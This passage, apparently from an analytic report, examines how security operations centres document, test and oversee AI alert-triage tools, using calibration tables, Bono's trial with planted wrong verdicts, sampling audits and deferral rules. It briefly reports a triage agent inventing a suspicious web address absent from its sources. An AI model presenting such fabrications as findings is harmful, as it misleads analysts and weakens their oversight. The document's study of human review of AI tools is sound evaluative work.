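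Few SOCs have reliable figures for these calculations, but an analyst can do a rough version without arithmetic by asking whether any plausible result of the missing search would reverse the verdict.

Gaps that trigger no warning are harder to deal with. If a machine never had logging software, no log goes offline and no heartbeat stops. Software can find some of these machines by comparing those that appear in network traffic with those that send logs. It can't find knowledge that exists only in someone's head, such as the purpose of the undocumented scanner that looked like NCSA's most persistent attacker.

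A tool can also search the right source badly, as AIDA did when it searched for a web address that occurred only once. Every source was online and no search failed, so a case record of that investigation would have listed no gaps. An analyst should therefore not take an empty list of gaps as proof that an investigation was complete. The other safeguard is to go back to the record whenever a dismissed alert turns out to be real, find out what the tool lacked, and add that source or search to the tool documentation.

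### What software logs and what the model claims

The "Written by" column in the FS-07 record shows which entries come from ordinary software and which come from the model. Software can log the version, searches, counts and times without involving the model. The model writes the evidence for and against an attack, the alternatives and the probability, and these claims may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

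Software can check some of those claims. If the model has to attach a search result to every factual statement, a short program can confirm that the result exists and contains the address, user or time in question. AIDA's Adversary performs a similar check. Neither check shows that the evidence justifies the conclusion, and in the mail case the inference was wrong even though the records were genuine.

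Writing the records takes little computation. The rationales in Zhao's system come to about 150 tokens per alert, less than 1% of the roughly 34,000 tokens that AIDA processes. The main expense is the analysts' time to read them. At two minutes each, reading the records for NCSA's daily alerts would take 57 people a full working day. A SOC can record every verdict, but analysts will read only the records for escalated alerts and a sample of the rest. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA's ledger as a record for analysts but have not yet tested how analysts use it, including whether it saves them effort or leads them to overrule the tool.

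Case records also collect sensitive information in one place. The record for FS-07 names an account and a finance server, and others could include private messages, or passwords that someone typed into a command. Storing only a reference to each log entry would avoid copying this information, but the reference becomes useless once the SOC deletes the log, as NCSA does with its connection logs after two years. A compromise is to copy only the few entries the verdict depended on, restrict who can open them, and delete them on a fixed date, subject to any legal duty to keep logs.

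### Standards for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have spent two decades trying to get human analysts to record much the same things. They began partly because an October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was badly wrong and stated levels of confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required by law reviews of how analysts reach and express their judgments, and the agencies' common standards followed in 2007.

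*Analytic Standards* (2015) is the current version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and its causes, including gaps in their knowledge, and assess plausible alternatives. Analysts must also keep information separate from assumptions and judgments, which is the purpose of the "Written by" column. Where appropriate, they should identify evidence that would change a judgment. They may include personal information only when it serves a specific analytic purpose, a rule a SOC could adopt for its case records.

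ICD 203 distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. Analysts may not combine the two in one sentence. In the FS-07 record, the likelihood of an attack is 5%, and confidence in that figure is low because nobody knows which program sent the files.

Human analysts have found this distinction hard to apply. A research paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), based on information up to April 2019, found that analysts stated their confidence more often after the reforms, but that agencies disagreed about what "high", "moderate" and "low" meant. Most products appeared to default to "moderate". Repeated revisions of the guidance had not solved the problem, and senior readers remained confused. The paper concentrates on failures because it argues for reform, but a triage tool that had to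 choose among three words would probably have the same problem. A list of missing sources is more useful than a rating of "moderate" because an analyst can look for those sources.

The evidence that ICD 203 improved analysis is thin. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* examined whether people can grade reports consistently against the directive's standards. It concludes that the grades are at least fairly reliable, that even novices' grades correlate moderately with expert judgments, and that training can improve both reliability and agreement with experts. The study does not establish whether well-reasoned reports are also more accurate, which is what a SOC would most want to know.

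### Recording where information came from

In a companion directive, ICD 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), ODNI tells analysts to cite the most original source available so that readers can find and assess it. A source descriptor describes whatever affects the source's quality, such as its age, completeness and risk of deception. For complex products, ODNI strongly encourages a summary of which sources really corroborate each other and which conflict.

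In the supplier example, a case record that followed these rules would have cited one malware report instead of three threat feeds.

ICD 206 also requires agencies to keep a record of any source that might change or disappear, usually for at least a year. Threat feeds change all the time, so a tool that relies on a listing should save a copy of the entry when it uses it. In an emergency, analysts may publish first and add the sources within 30 days. A SOC could allow the same delay for the explanations in a case record, but not for the search log, since software logs searches as it runs them.

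Many intelligence and police services also grade their information. They rate the reliability of the source with a letter from A to F and the credibility of the particular claim with a number from 1 to 6. A usually dependable feed can therefore get a good letter while one of its unconfirmed listings gets a poor number. F and 6 mean that there is no basis for a judgment, so an unknown source is not graded as a bad one. In a 1976 trial described by the National Intelligence University, the US Defense Intelligence Agency gave probabilities as percentages and used letters for confidence in the source material. The agency discontinued the trial, but its later products still took the quality of the evidence into account.

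In December 2024, ODNI extended its sourcing rules to AI, Federal News Network reported. According to a summary by Pangea Research, the new standard treats an AI tool as a source. Analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge its output, such as the version, the prompt, the accuracy rate and the confidence threshold. When a data provider is not the original source, they must also record who created the data and what the provider changed. Neither account gives evidence on whether analysts follow the rules or whether readers make better judgments as a result.

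Detailed documentation could also help attackers. An intruder could use a list of machines without a program log to choose where to hide, and one who can open the case records can find out whether anyone has noticed. ODNI removes sourcing information from products before releasing them to the public, and a vendor could likewise publish a general description and give customers the full version in confidence. Analysts should still have the list, because without it they will misread searches that come back empty due to missing data, and attackers can find some blind spots by trial and error anyway.

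### Model cards and datasheets

The closest precedent for tool documentation comes from machine learning. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record, called a model card, with every model they release. It argued that existing models made systematic errors that were discovered only after the models were in use and had harmed people. Model cards complement *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposed describing the data used to train and test models.

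*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reproduces the suggested contents of a model card, which include the model's version and type, its intended and unsuitable uses, decision thresholds, evaluation data, and results for separate groups and combinations of groups. Model cards were designed to report results for groups of people, but a security vendor could report them for Windows laptops, Linux servers and factory controllers. The template allows for cases where developers cannot describe their training data. A vendor that keeps its data secret can still publish error rates, and customers can measure error rates themselves.

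Developers have widely adopted model cards, but they often omit or skimp on the sections about weaknesses. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% addressed bias and fairness, often superficially, and few described limitations in depth.

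*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards and categorised the content of their completed limitations sections. About 30% covered limitations of the data and 27% limitations of the model. Another 12% contained disclaimers, such as "not intended for production". Among the top 100 cards, 89% had disclaimers. These may protect the developer, but they do not help users predict where the model will fail.

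Neither study covered security products in particular or tested whether cards help people choose or use models better. But they show that people tend to fill a "Limitations" field with boilerplate. A field that requires counts is harder to fill with stock phrases. For example, "missed 16 of 80 attacks on Linux servers" gives a customer something to check, unlike "may be less accurate on some systems", which could apply to any tool.

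### Testing a claimed bias

Testing a tool for bias against any type of system requires running it on alerts whose correct answers are known and counting its errors separately for each type. A vendor's statement that its tool has no known bias is not evidence, and neither is the plausible list a language model will produce when asked for its own biases. The results below are invented. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, a range of true miss rates reasonably compatible with the test.

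| System | Attacks in test | Missed | Miss rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows laptops | 200 | 8 | 4% | 2–8% |
| Linux servers | 80 | 16 | 20% | 13–30% |
| Factory controllers | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4–62% |
| All systems | 285 | 25 | 9% | 6–13% |

The overall miss rate was 9%, but the tool missed attacks on Linux servers five times as often as attacks on laptops. The ranges for the two rates do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The type of system may still not be the cause, because the attacks on the servers may have been harder to detect. Testers can check this by staging the same attacks on both. They also need to compare false alarms, since a tool could catch more attacks on laptops by escalating more of their alerts.

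The test included only five attacks on factory controllers, too few to show whether the tool performs as well on them as on laptops or misses more than half of the attacks. The documentation should describe the tool as untested on controllers, because "no known bias" would make a lack of data look like a good result. Bespoke systems will often have too little test data, since few organisations have the same ones and attacks on any single one are rare.

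Published results sometimes contain enough detail for a rough test. On ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt missed 32% of the alerts from an attacker listing a web server's directories (40 of 126) and 50% of those from scans for weaknesses in WordPress (47 of 94). It seems to have been worse at recognising WordPress scans, but all these alerts came from one staged attack, so they are not independent cases.

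Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison between datasets. Their models missed 6.5% of high-risk alerts on data like their training data and 31.7% on the unfamiliar public dataset. After training on 500 examples from that dataset, they still missed 19.9%. The datasets differ in many respects, so it is unclear which difference caused the errors. A customer whose network resembles neither dataset should still expect the tool to perform worse than its reported figure until a local test shows otherwise.

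Labels from analysts who share the tool's bias would hide its errors, just as agreement scores would, so the correct answers should come from staged attacks where possible.

### Testing stated confidence

If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the alerts it rates as having a 10% chance of being an attack are attacks. A single right or wrong answer cannot show whether a tool is well calibrated. AIDA's Strategist was 95% confident when it wrongly proposed escalating the mail alert, but a well-calibrated tool would also be wrong in about 5% of the cases where it was that confident.

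ICD 203 assigns a range of probabilities to each of its expressions of likelihood, and those ranges can serve as the rows of a calibration table. In this invented test of 1,000 alerts, the tool used four of the seven ranges:

| Stated probability of an attack | Alerts | Average stated | Attacks expected | Actual attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% ("almost no chance") | 700 | 2% | 14 | 35 (5%) |
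| 5–20% ("very unlikely") | 150 | 10% | 15 | 24 (16%) |
| 55–80% ("likely") | 50 | 70% | 35 | 30 (60%) |
| 95–99% ("almost certain") | 100 | 97% | 97 | 71 (71%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 16% | 161 | 160 (16%) |

The totals match almost perfectly, but the tool is overconfident at both ends. If the SOC dismissed everything in the top row, it would dismiss 35 attacks, two and a half times as many as the tool's probabilities implied. The calibration error averaged over all the alerts is only 0.06, which hides this problem, so a single average is a poor substitute for the table.

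The base-rate problem affects this table too. Attacks are far rarer at NCSA than the 16% in this test, so if the tool sorted alerts equally well there, only about 1 in 780 of its "almost certain" alerts would be real, compared with 71% in the test. A vendor's calibration table from a staged attack can therefore be very misleading in a working SOC, so each SOC needs to build its own.

The upper rows are easy to fill in from daily work, because analysts investigate escalated alerts anyway. For the lower rows, someone has to investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 dismissed alerts are attacks, analysts would need to check about 3,000 and find no attacks. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours. A SOC could do this over a year, but it could not realistically confirm a claim of 1 in 100,000.

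Published triage systems often report a confidence score without testing it. Zhao's models attach one to every verdict, and the system sends low-confidence alerts to a general-purpose model or a person. None of the paper's six performance measures shows whether the scores match the models' accuracy.

AIDA's Adversary scores the strength of its own objections from 0 to 1. Tsegai and colleagues report that the score was at least 0.8 in all 31 cases where the Judge overturned the proposed verdict, and at most 0.2 in the other 1,216 cases. All 31 reversals were correct, so AIDA's 19 errors must all be among the 1,216 cases with low scores. An analyst who reviewed only the alerts with strong objections would not have found any of those errors.

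### Visible gaps at Splunk

Splunk, which sells SIEM software, uses several of these ideas to triage reports of vulnerabilities in its own products. Nitu describes the system first-hand in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*. All the results are self-reported, and vulnerability reports are far fewer than alerts and take much longer to assess.

A language model works from written instructions about Splunk's products, their known bugs and the evidence that each verdict requires. It proposes one of seven verdicts, such as "confirmed", "duplicate" or "false positive", and must cite evidence for each conclusion. The system treats everything in a report as a claim to check, so the text cannot change its instructions or lower its standard of proof. When a verdict depends on the product's code, two AI reviewers work separately and the system then compares their findings.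 If the reviewers disagree or proof is missing, the system does not post a verdict.

The system needs positive proof to reject a report. To reject one as a duplicate, for example, it has to show that both reports have the same root cause and affect the same operation. Otherwise the result stays "incomplete". CORTEX, by contrast, counts cases without enough proof among the alerts that need no action.

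Nitu reports that triage used to take two or three hours per report and that the system was up to 20 times faster, which would cut the time to as little as six to nine minutes. During two months of tests, Nitu corrected the system whenever its verdict differed from the reviewers', and by the end the earlier kinds of mismatch no longer appeared. This is encouraging, but because the team kept adjusting the system during the tests, the results don't show how it performs on new kinds of report.

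Nitu argues that a claim such as "99% confidence" is "decoration, not an accuracy metric" without a defined population, known answers and a denominator. Nitu is right, but doesn't give the number of mismatches, the number of reports tested or the share that ended as "incomplete". That share would show how much work the evidence rules send back to people. Nitu does say that the team tracks changed verdicts, reopened cases and wrongly identified duplicates, so Splunk may have the data for a proper error rate.

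After the tests, Nitu let the system post verdicts to Splunk's internal tickets automatically when the evidence requirements are met. It is unclear how much people still check, because in one passage a person reviews the evidence for each verdict, while in a later one people review only the exceptions. If the later passage is accurate, nobody would routinely see a wrong verdict that came with plausible evidence and no visible gap.

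## How well people catch the tool's mistakes

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, such as a tool's recommendation to isolate a healthy server. It also leads to errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an analyst might miss an intruder because the tool dismissed the alert, and may not find out for months.

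Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of language models. The interviewees rated over-reliance highest, above invented facts. One security chief said the main worry had shifted from false alarms to missing real attacks.

### Why people stop checking

People who check a reliable tool rarely find a mistake. If a tool is right 99% of the time and each check takes ten minutes, even a perfect reviewer spends an average of nearly 17 hours for every mistake found. After weeks without finding one, most people would check less. A SOC manager in Thurner's study said that people get good results from a language model in daily life, start using it at work, skip one review "because it's easier", and then skip more. A few of the practitioners in the study admitted that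 they did not always verify the output.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In Elastic's SOC, an analyst can accept the agents' verdict with one click, but disputing it presumably means investigating the alert.

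Time pressure may make mistakes worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a measure of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. Changes from right to wrong made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

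A fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that analysts can't check quickly may therefore do more harm than good. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study in which analysts made little use of an explainable-AI tool, and the tool did not improve their accuracy. In the simulated security operations centre of *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses*, the phrasing of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could push people towards over-reliance or lasting scepticism.

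Some groups resist bad AI advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI was wrong about an easy case, the study's statistical model predicted that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would follow it. Training may explain the gap, although cadets differ from the public in many other ways. Experiments on the public could therefore overstate how often professional analysts follow wrong advice, and the only way to find out is to test analysts.

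### A trial with planted mistakes

Few studies test how well people catch an AI triage tool's mistakes. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies measure how confidence signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate. The most informative trial so far comes from Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the company's own agent for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious, and deliberately made some of its verdicts wrong.

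Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts, gave each of them 25 emails, and assigned them at random to three groups:

- A control group of 52 worked without AI and saw the emails in random order.
- An "aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and the emails that the agent considered malicious came first.
- A "blind" group of 59 saw the emails in that same order, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

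The agent had classified every email in the collection correctly, so Bono introduced errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each queue contained five malicious emails, one of them mislabeled as harmless, and 20 harmless emails, one of them mislabeled as malicious. Bono told the analysts in the aware group that 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and spotting a malicious email earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless one.

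| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware analysts who judged it correctly | Control analysts who judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 46% | 52% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 54% | 83% |

Analysts who knew the agent's verdict tended to agree when it dismissed an email, whether or not it was right. As a result, 46% of them missed the malicious email that the agent had called harmless, compared with 17% of the control group. Knowing the verdict made no statistically clear difference when the agent flagged an email.

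Agreeing with the agent was still a sensible strategy on average. Of the 20 emails the agent dismissed, the aware analysts judged about 17 correctly and the control group about 13. Deferring to the agent made the aware analysts better at clearing harmless mail but worse at catching the agent's mistakes.

Part of the effect may come from the order of the emails. In the aware group, the wrongly dismissed email came after the suspicious emails, among 19 harmless ones, and that run of harmless emails could have made participants less alert. The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its results would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but the paper compares only the aware and control groups on this point.

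Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, and that they should not review its dismissals at all, because they mostly agree with them anyway. Microsoft's product already closes such emails without review. The trial supports the conclusion about malicious verdicts better than the one about dismissals. Scaling up its results to 2,000 dismissed emails, of which 100 are malicious, gives this comparison:

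| Who reviews the dismissals | Malicious emails caught (of 100) | Harmless emails wrongly flagged (of 1,900) | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 54 | 266 | 60 |
| Analysts who don't see it | 83 | 665 | 80 |

The hours are based on the trial's average times for harmless emails, 1.8 and 2.4 minutes (the paper labels these as seconds, but its totals only add up if they are minutes). Even analysts who defer to the agent would find one overlooked attack for every 67 minutes of work. That may be too much time to spend on ordinary phishing, but finding attacks at that rate is more than the "little benefit" Bono describes.

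The headline result, that analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. Its perfect record covers only 11 malicious emails, so its true recall could be as low as 76%, and recall was about 80% in Microsoft's larger internal samples. At 80% recall, the gain is still large, at 5.0 times, but people and the agent together catch only 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the loss at 4 percentage points and reports that it is not statistically significant. The paper had suggested that a difference within 3 points either way would count as safe, but the trial is too small to show that the loss is within that range.

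Other Microsoft studies mostly measure how much the tools help. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) found no clear change in the first two months after organisations adopted Security Copilot. In the third month, they resolved incidents 30% faster, a result that was barely statistically significant. Faster resolution doesn't show that analysts resolved the incidents correctly. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) found that accuracy rose by 34.5%, but its participants were administrators solving problems such as failed sign-ins.

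### An AI companion in a university SOC

Analysts may behave differently when they are responsible for real cases. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as Tier 1 analysts. The research team built a language-model agent, the Companion, that gathers evidence and drafts the closing report for an alert. It can only read data, so it cannot close a ticket or change a system. From the end of April to the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets of their choice.

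The analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 98 of the tickets (91%), but agreed with its verdict on only 72 (67%). They deleted the draft's recommended action on 34 tickets, and never added or strengthened one. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysts stayed in charge, which is true in one sense.

The direction of the changes is less reassuring. The following counts come from combining the paper's published figures:

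| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts lowered the severity of 34 verdicts, raised it for two, and accepted all 38 "benign" verdicts. Those 38 may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody checked them independently. The study therefore shows that analysts correct a tool that raises too many alarms, but it does not show whether they would notice one that raised too few.

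Analysts did catch some clear errors. In one case, the alert linked to a web page about a piece of malware as background reading, and the Companion reported the malware as if it were on the machine. In another, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared in none of its sources. An analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from, because nothing in the draft distinguished it from a genuine finding.

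Analysts used the tool much more when its evidence was easy to check. In its first month, when the Companion reported its lookups as text, they used it on three tickets. The researchers then attached screenshots, which the model could not fabricate, of the pages it had consulted. In the last four weeks of the usage record, analysts ran 48% of the SOC's tickets through it. This fits the finding that explanations help when checking is easy. But a screenshot confirms only what the tool found, so it does not help when the tool failed to look in the right place.

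### How many verdicts a team can review

Even a careful analyst needs time. The minutes available for each review are:

minutes per review = 60 × analyst hours per day ÷ reviews per day

The three analysts who used the Companion most took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket, including interruptions, so ten minutes is a reasonable working estimate. At 40 hours a week each, NCSA's nine team members work a total of about 51 hours a day, averaged over seven days. Assuming half of that time goes to triage, they have about 26 hours a day for reviews.

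At AIDA's false-positive rate of 1.17%, about 161 of NCSA's 13,764 daily alerts would go to review, which would take about 27 hours at ten minutes each. That is slightly over the team's limit, so a normal day could not clear the backlog left by a busy one.

| What the team reviews | Reviews per day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations, at a false-positive rate of 1.17% | 161 | 9.6 minutes |
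| Escalations, at 5% | 688 | 2.2 minutes |
| Escalations, at 10% | 1,376 | 1.1 minutes |
| Every verdict | 13,764 | 7 seconds |

Approval becomes a formality when reviewers have less time for each alert than they need to open the evidence that could reverse the tool's verdict. In this example, that probably happens somewhere between the first two rows. Most of Thurner's participants wanted language models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That is reasonable for a single alert, but across a whole queue the extra false alarms leave less time for each check and make automation bias more likely.

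Designers often overlook analysts' limited time. *After the Breach* (2024) examined 11 automated analysis systems and found that only one took it into account.

A SOC can learn little about rubber-stamping from how often reviewers disagree with the tool. If the tool is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its verdicts and someone who never looks approves 100%. Frequent disagreement doesn't prove that reviewers are checking usefully either. The aware analysts in Bono's trial disputed about 16% of the agent's dismissals, and at the trial's error rates five out of six of those objections were wrong.

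### Why reviewing escalations is not enough

Many SOCs would put their limited hours into escalated alerts, because those look most dangerous. This can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover an attack that the tool dismissed. If the tool escalates a share r of real attacks, and reviewers confirm a share a of those, the combined recall is:

recall = r × a

When analysts review only the alerts that the tool escalates, they and the tool together can't catch a larger share of attacks than the tool flags alone. In Bono's trial, an agent with 80% recall and analysts who confirmed 88% of its correct alarms would together catch 70% of the attacks, so reviewing the escalations would lower recall by ten points.

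Reviewing dismissals adds a second term. If people look at a share s of the dismissals and recognise a share c of the attacks among them, then:

recall = r × a + (1 − r) × s × c

If reviewers checked every dismissal with the aware analysts' 54% success rate, recall would rise from 70% to 81%. Reviewing 3% of dismissals would add only 0.3 percentage points. A small sample is therefore almost useless for catching attacks, and its purpose is to estimate how many the tool misses.

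### What a sample of dismissals can show

Suppose a SOC picks 300 dismissed alerts at random, investigates each one thoroughly and finds no attacks. If a share p of all dismissals were really attacks, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

About 100 attacks could therefore still have gone unnoticed after 10,000 dismissals, even though investigators found none in the sample, which took 50 hours to check at ten minutes per alert. The bound assumes that the investigators never miss an attack. If they recognised only 54% of attacks, like the aware analysts in the trial, the bound would rise to 1.8%, or 184 attacks.

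The result is even weaker evidence when attacks are rare. At NCSA's rate, 10,000 alerts include one real attack alert on average. A broken tool that dismissed all 10,000 would miss every attack, yet only 1 in 10,000 of its dismissals would be wrong. It would pass this audit 97% of the time, because a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of containing the attack alert.

Random samples also neglect small groups. In this invented example, 9,000 of the dismissals concern ordinary laptops and 1,000 concern old servers. A stratified sample, which draws a set number from each group, divides the same 300 checks differently. The table shows how many attacks could remain in each group if the checks found none:

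| Group | Checks in a random sample | Attacks that could remain | Checks in an equal split | Attacks that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 laptop alerts | 270 | 99 | 150 | 178 |
| 1,000 server alerts | 30 | 95 | 150 | 20 |

With a random sample, reviewers can't rule out that nearly a tenth of the server dismissals are attacks. Splitting the sample equally between servers and laptops lowers that limit to 2%, but reviewers learn less about the laptops. The split is still better if an intrusion on a server would do more damage.

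It is also useful to divide the sample by whether the agent found any records before dismissing the alert. In Tsegai and colleagues' published counts for the five common approaches on ALERT-BENCH, 18% of dismissals were wrong when the agent had found no records, compared with 9% when it had found some. Dismissals made without any records therefore deserve more than their proportional share of the checks.

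Dividing the sample differently can't add attacks to it, so measuring recall requires planting some. If a SOC stages 60 different attacks and the tool escalates all of them, its recall on attacks of that kind is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. At NCSA's rate, analysts would have to review about 600,000 alerts to find 60 real attack alerts. The staged attacks must differ from one another, because 60 copies of one attack would mostly repeat the same test. Staged attacks also don't test whether the tool catches methods the testers didn't think of.

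Besides staging attacks to test the tool, a SOC can test its reviewers by attaching a wrong verdict to a case whose answer it knows, as Bono did. Spreading these cases over a shift would also show whether analysts become less accurate during the shift, which Ndichu and colleagues count as one of three signs of alert fatigue. Analysts should know that such tests happen but not which cases are tests. Someone on duty has to know the answers so that the team doesn't shut down a real system in response to a planted attack.

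### Ways to organise the review

In one design, the analyst reads the alert and the records and writes down a judgement before seeing the tool's verdict. If the two disagree, the analyst has to name the evidence that settles the matter or pass the case to a colleague. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, and the control group's much better record on the wrongly dismissed email suggests the same.

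The control group also wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had correctly dismissed, so a SOC that copied its method would have many false objections to settle. A first judgement also doesn't protect people completely. The medical experts had all made one and still switched to a wrong answer 38 times, so a study should not treat a change of mind as an improvement. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* logged how often participants changed their judgement after reading an explanation, which is informative only alongside a count of how many changes were right.

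A tool could collect the records and hide its verdict until the analyst had given one. This would keep much of the time saving, because analysts in the university SOC spent most of their time on a ticket copying values between systems and only a small fraction on judgement. Banstola and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and the tool's choice of records could still mislead the analyst.

Another design adds a separate challenger, a person or second model, to argue against the verdict. Some SOCs already require two people to approve a new response procedure. A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses 46% of wrong dismissals, together they miss 21% when their errors are independent, but still 46% when the same misleading explanation fools both. Asking a model to reconsider its own verdict worsened results on ALERT-BENCH. AIDA's separate challenger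 did better, but all 31 verdicts that changed after its objections were false alarms. To catch missed attacks, a challenger would have to concentrate on dismissals and search sources that the first reviewer had not used.

A tool can also defer, which means handing a case to a person instead of deciding it. The simplest version defers whenever the tool's confidence is below a threshold. Learning to defer is more ambitious, because the tool learns from past cases where people do better than it does. It should defer when:

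chance the tool is wrong × cost of the error > chance the person is wrong × cost of the error + cost of the review

Suppose missing an attack is as bad as losing 100 hours of work, and a review takes ten minutes. If the tool has a 2% chance of being wrong and the analyst 0.5%, the expected loss is 2 hours without a review and 40 minutes with one, including the review time, so the tool should pass the alert to the analyst. If the tool's chance of error is 0.1%, the expected loss without a review is six minutes, which is less than the review would take, so the tool should close the alert.

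The survey by Ndichu and colleagues includes one system of this type for alerts, Learning to Defer with Human Feedback, described in a 2025 preprint. Few of the triage tool studies in the survey used real SOC alerts.

The Companion's 40 "uncertain" verdicts had much the same effect as deferring to the analysts, although it was not built to learn when to defer. The analysts closed 26 of those cases as benign, and 15 of the 26 came from the same rule, which fires when someone sets up a certain kind of network tunnel. The analysts knew that university students often do this, but the Companion had no way to look that up. A tool that learned from the analysts' decisions could stop referring tunnel alerts to them, which would save time but could lead them to miss an intruder who used a tunnel.

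Deferral also depends on the tool flagging the alerts it might get wrong. Deferral based on objections from AIDA's challenger would have caught none of AIDA's errors on ALERT-BENCH. A SOC still needs random samples and planted attacks to catch confident mistakes.

### Loss of skill

All of these designs assume that analysts can still recognise an attack without help. One analyst in Thurner's study doubted that this would last and asked, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" The same analyst expected a generation of SOC analysts who cannot work without language models. In the university SOC, one of the Companion's most frequent users said after about three months, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

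These are worries and habits, and neither study measured whether anyone's skills declined. *Trusting the Tool* cites some support from recent research on office work, in which fluent AI help left people with a strong sense of understanding even though they learned the least.

Junior analysts probably have the most to lose from automation, because many of them learn what normal activity looks like by doing first triage, the work that SOCs most want to automate. Several of Thurner's participants thought language models were most useful to juniors, while others thought only experts could reliably spot the models' mistakes. If both groups are right, the analysts whom the models help most can't reliably check their output.

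AI tools can also help analysts learn. A security chief in the same study said that new staff learned the job much faster with a language-model training system, and the frequent Companion user said that the time saved on routine steps went into deeper analysis. A SOC could find out which effect is stronger by having its analysts solve a few known cases without the tool every few months and comparing their scores over time. This would also prepare them for days when the tool is offline.

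### The case for more autonomy

The first arguments for letting tools decide alone are speed and volume. CrowdStrike reports that intruders take an average of 48 minutes to spread to other machines, while NCSA took nearly three and a half hours to act on its database break-in. The security chiefs in Thurner's study said automation was essential at their scale. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already uses a language model to triage alerts about logins from two distant places in an impossibly short time. An analyst argued that acting late is riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

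The analysts who worked without AI in Bono's trial missed about a fifth of the malicious emails, and more than half of the emails they flagged were harmless. Analysts who reviewed the agent's alarms rejected 12% of the correct ones. If an agent had 80% precision and 80% recall, requiring human approval would raise its precision to 88% but cut its recall to 70%. If a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm, the SOC would do better to let every alarm take effect without approval.

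The people who make this case have reasons to favour it. Microsoft and CrowdStrike sell security products, and Bono's advice to leave dismissals unreviewed describes how Microsoft's agent already works. Security chiefs have to control costs, and many of Thurner's participants felt economic pressure to adopt AI quickly. None of this makes the figures wrong, and the trial was designed well enough to produce the strongest evidence against its own recommendation.

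Most of those practitioners still preferred a tool that assists over one that decides. They pointed out that a language model often lacks local knowledge. For example, one kept flagging a company's nightly backups as data theft. They also expected attackers to target the tools. One security chief asked who would be responsible if a customer's files were encrypted because a model made a mistake.

Speed is a reason to escalate alerts automatically and perhaps to contain attacks automatically, although a countermeasure can do damage of its own. Closing a harmless alert sooner doesn't stop an attacker, so the reason to automate dismissals is the shortage of staff. How far a SOC can automate them depends on how many attacks the tool misses.

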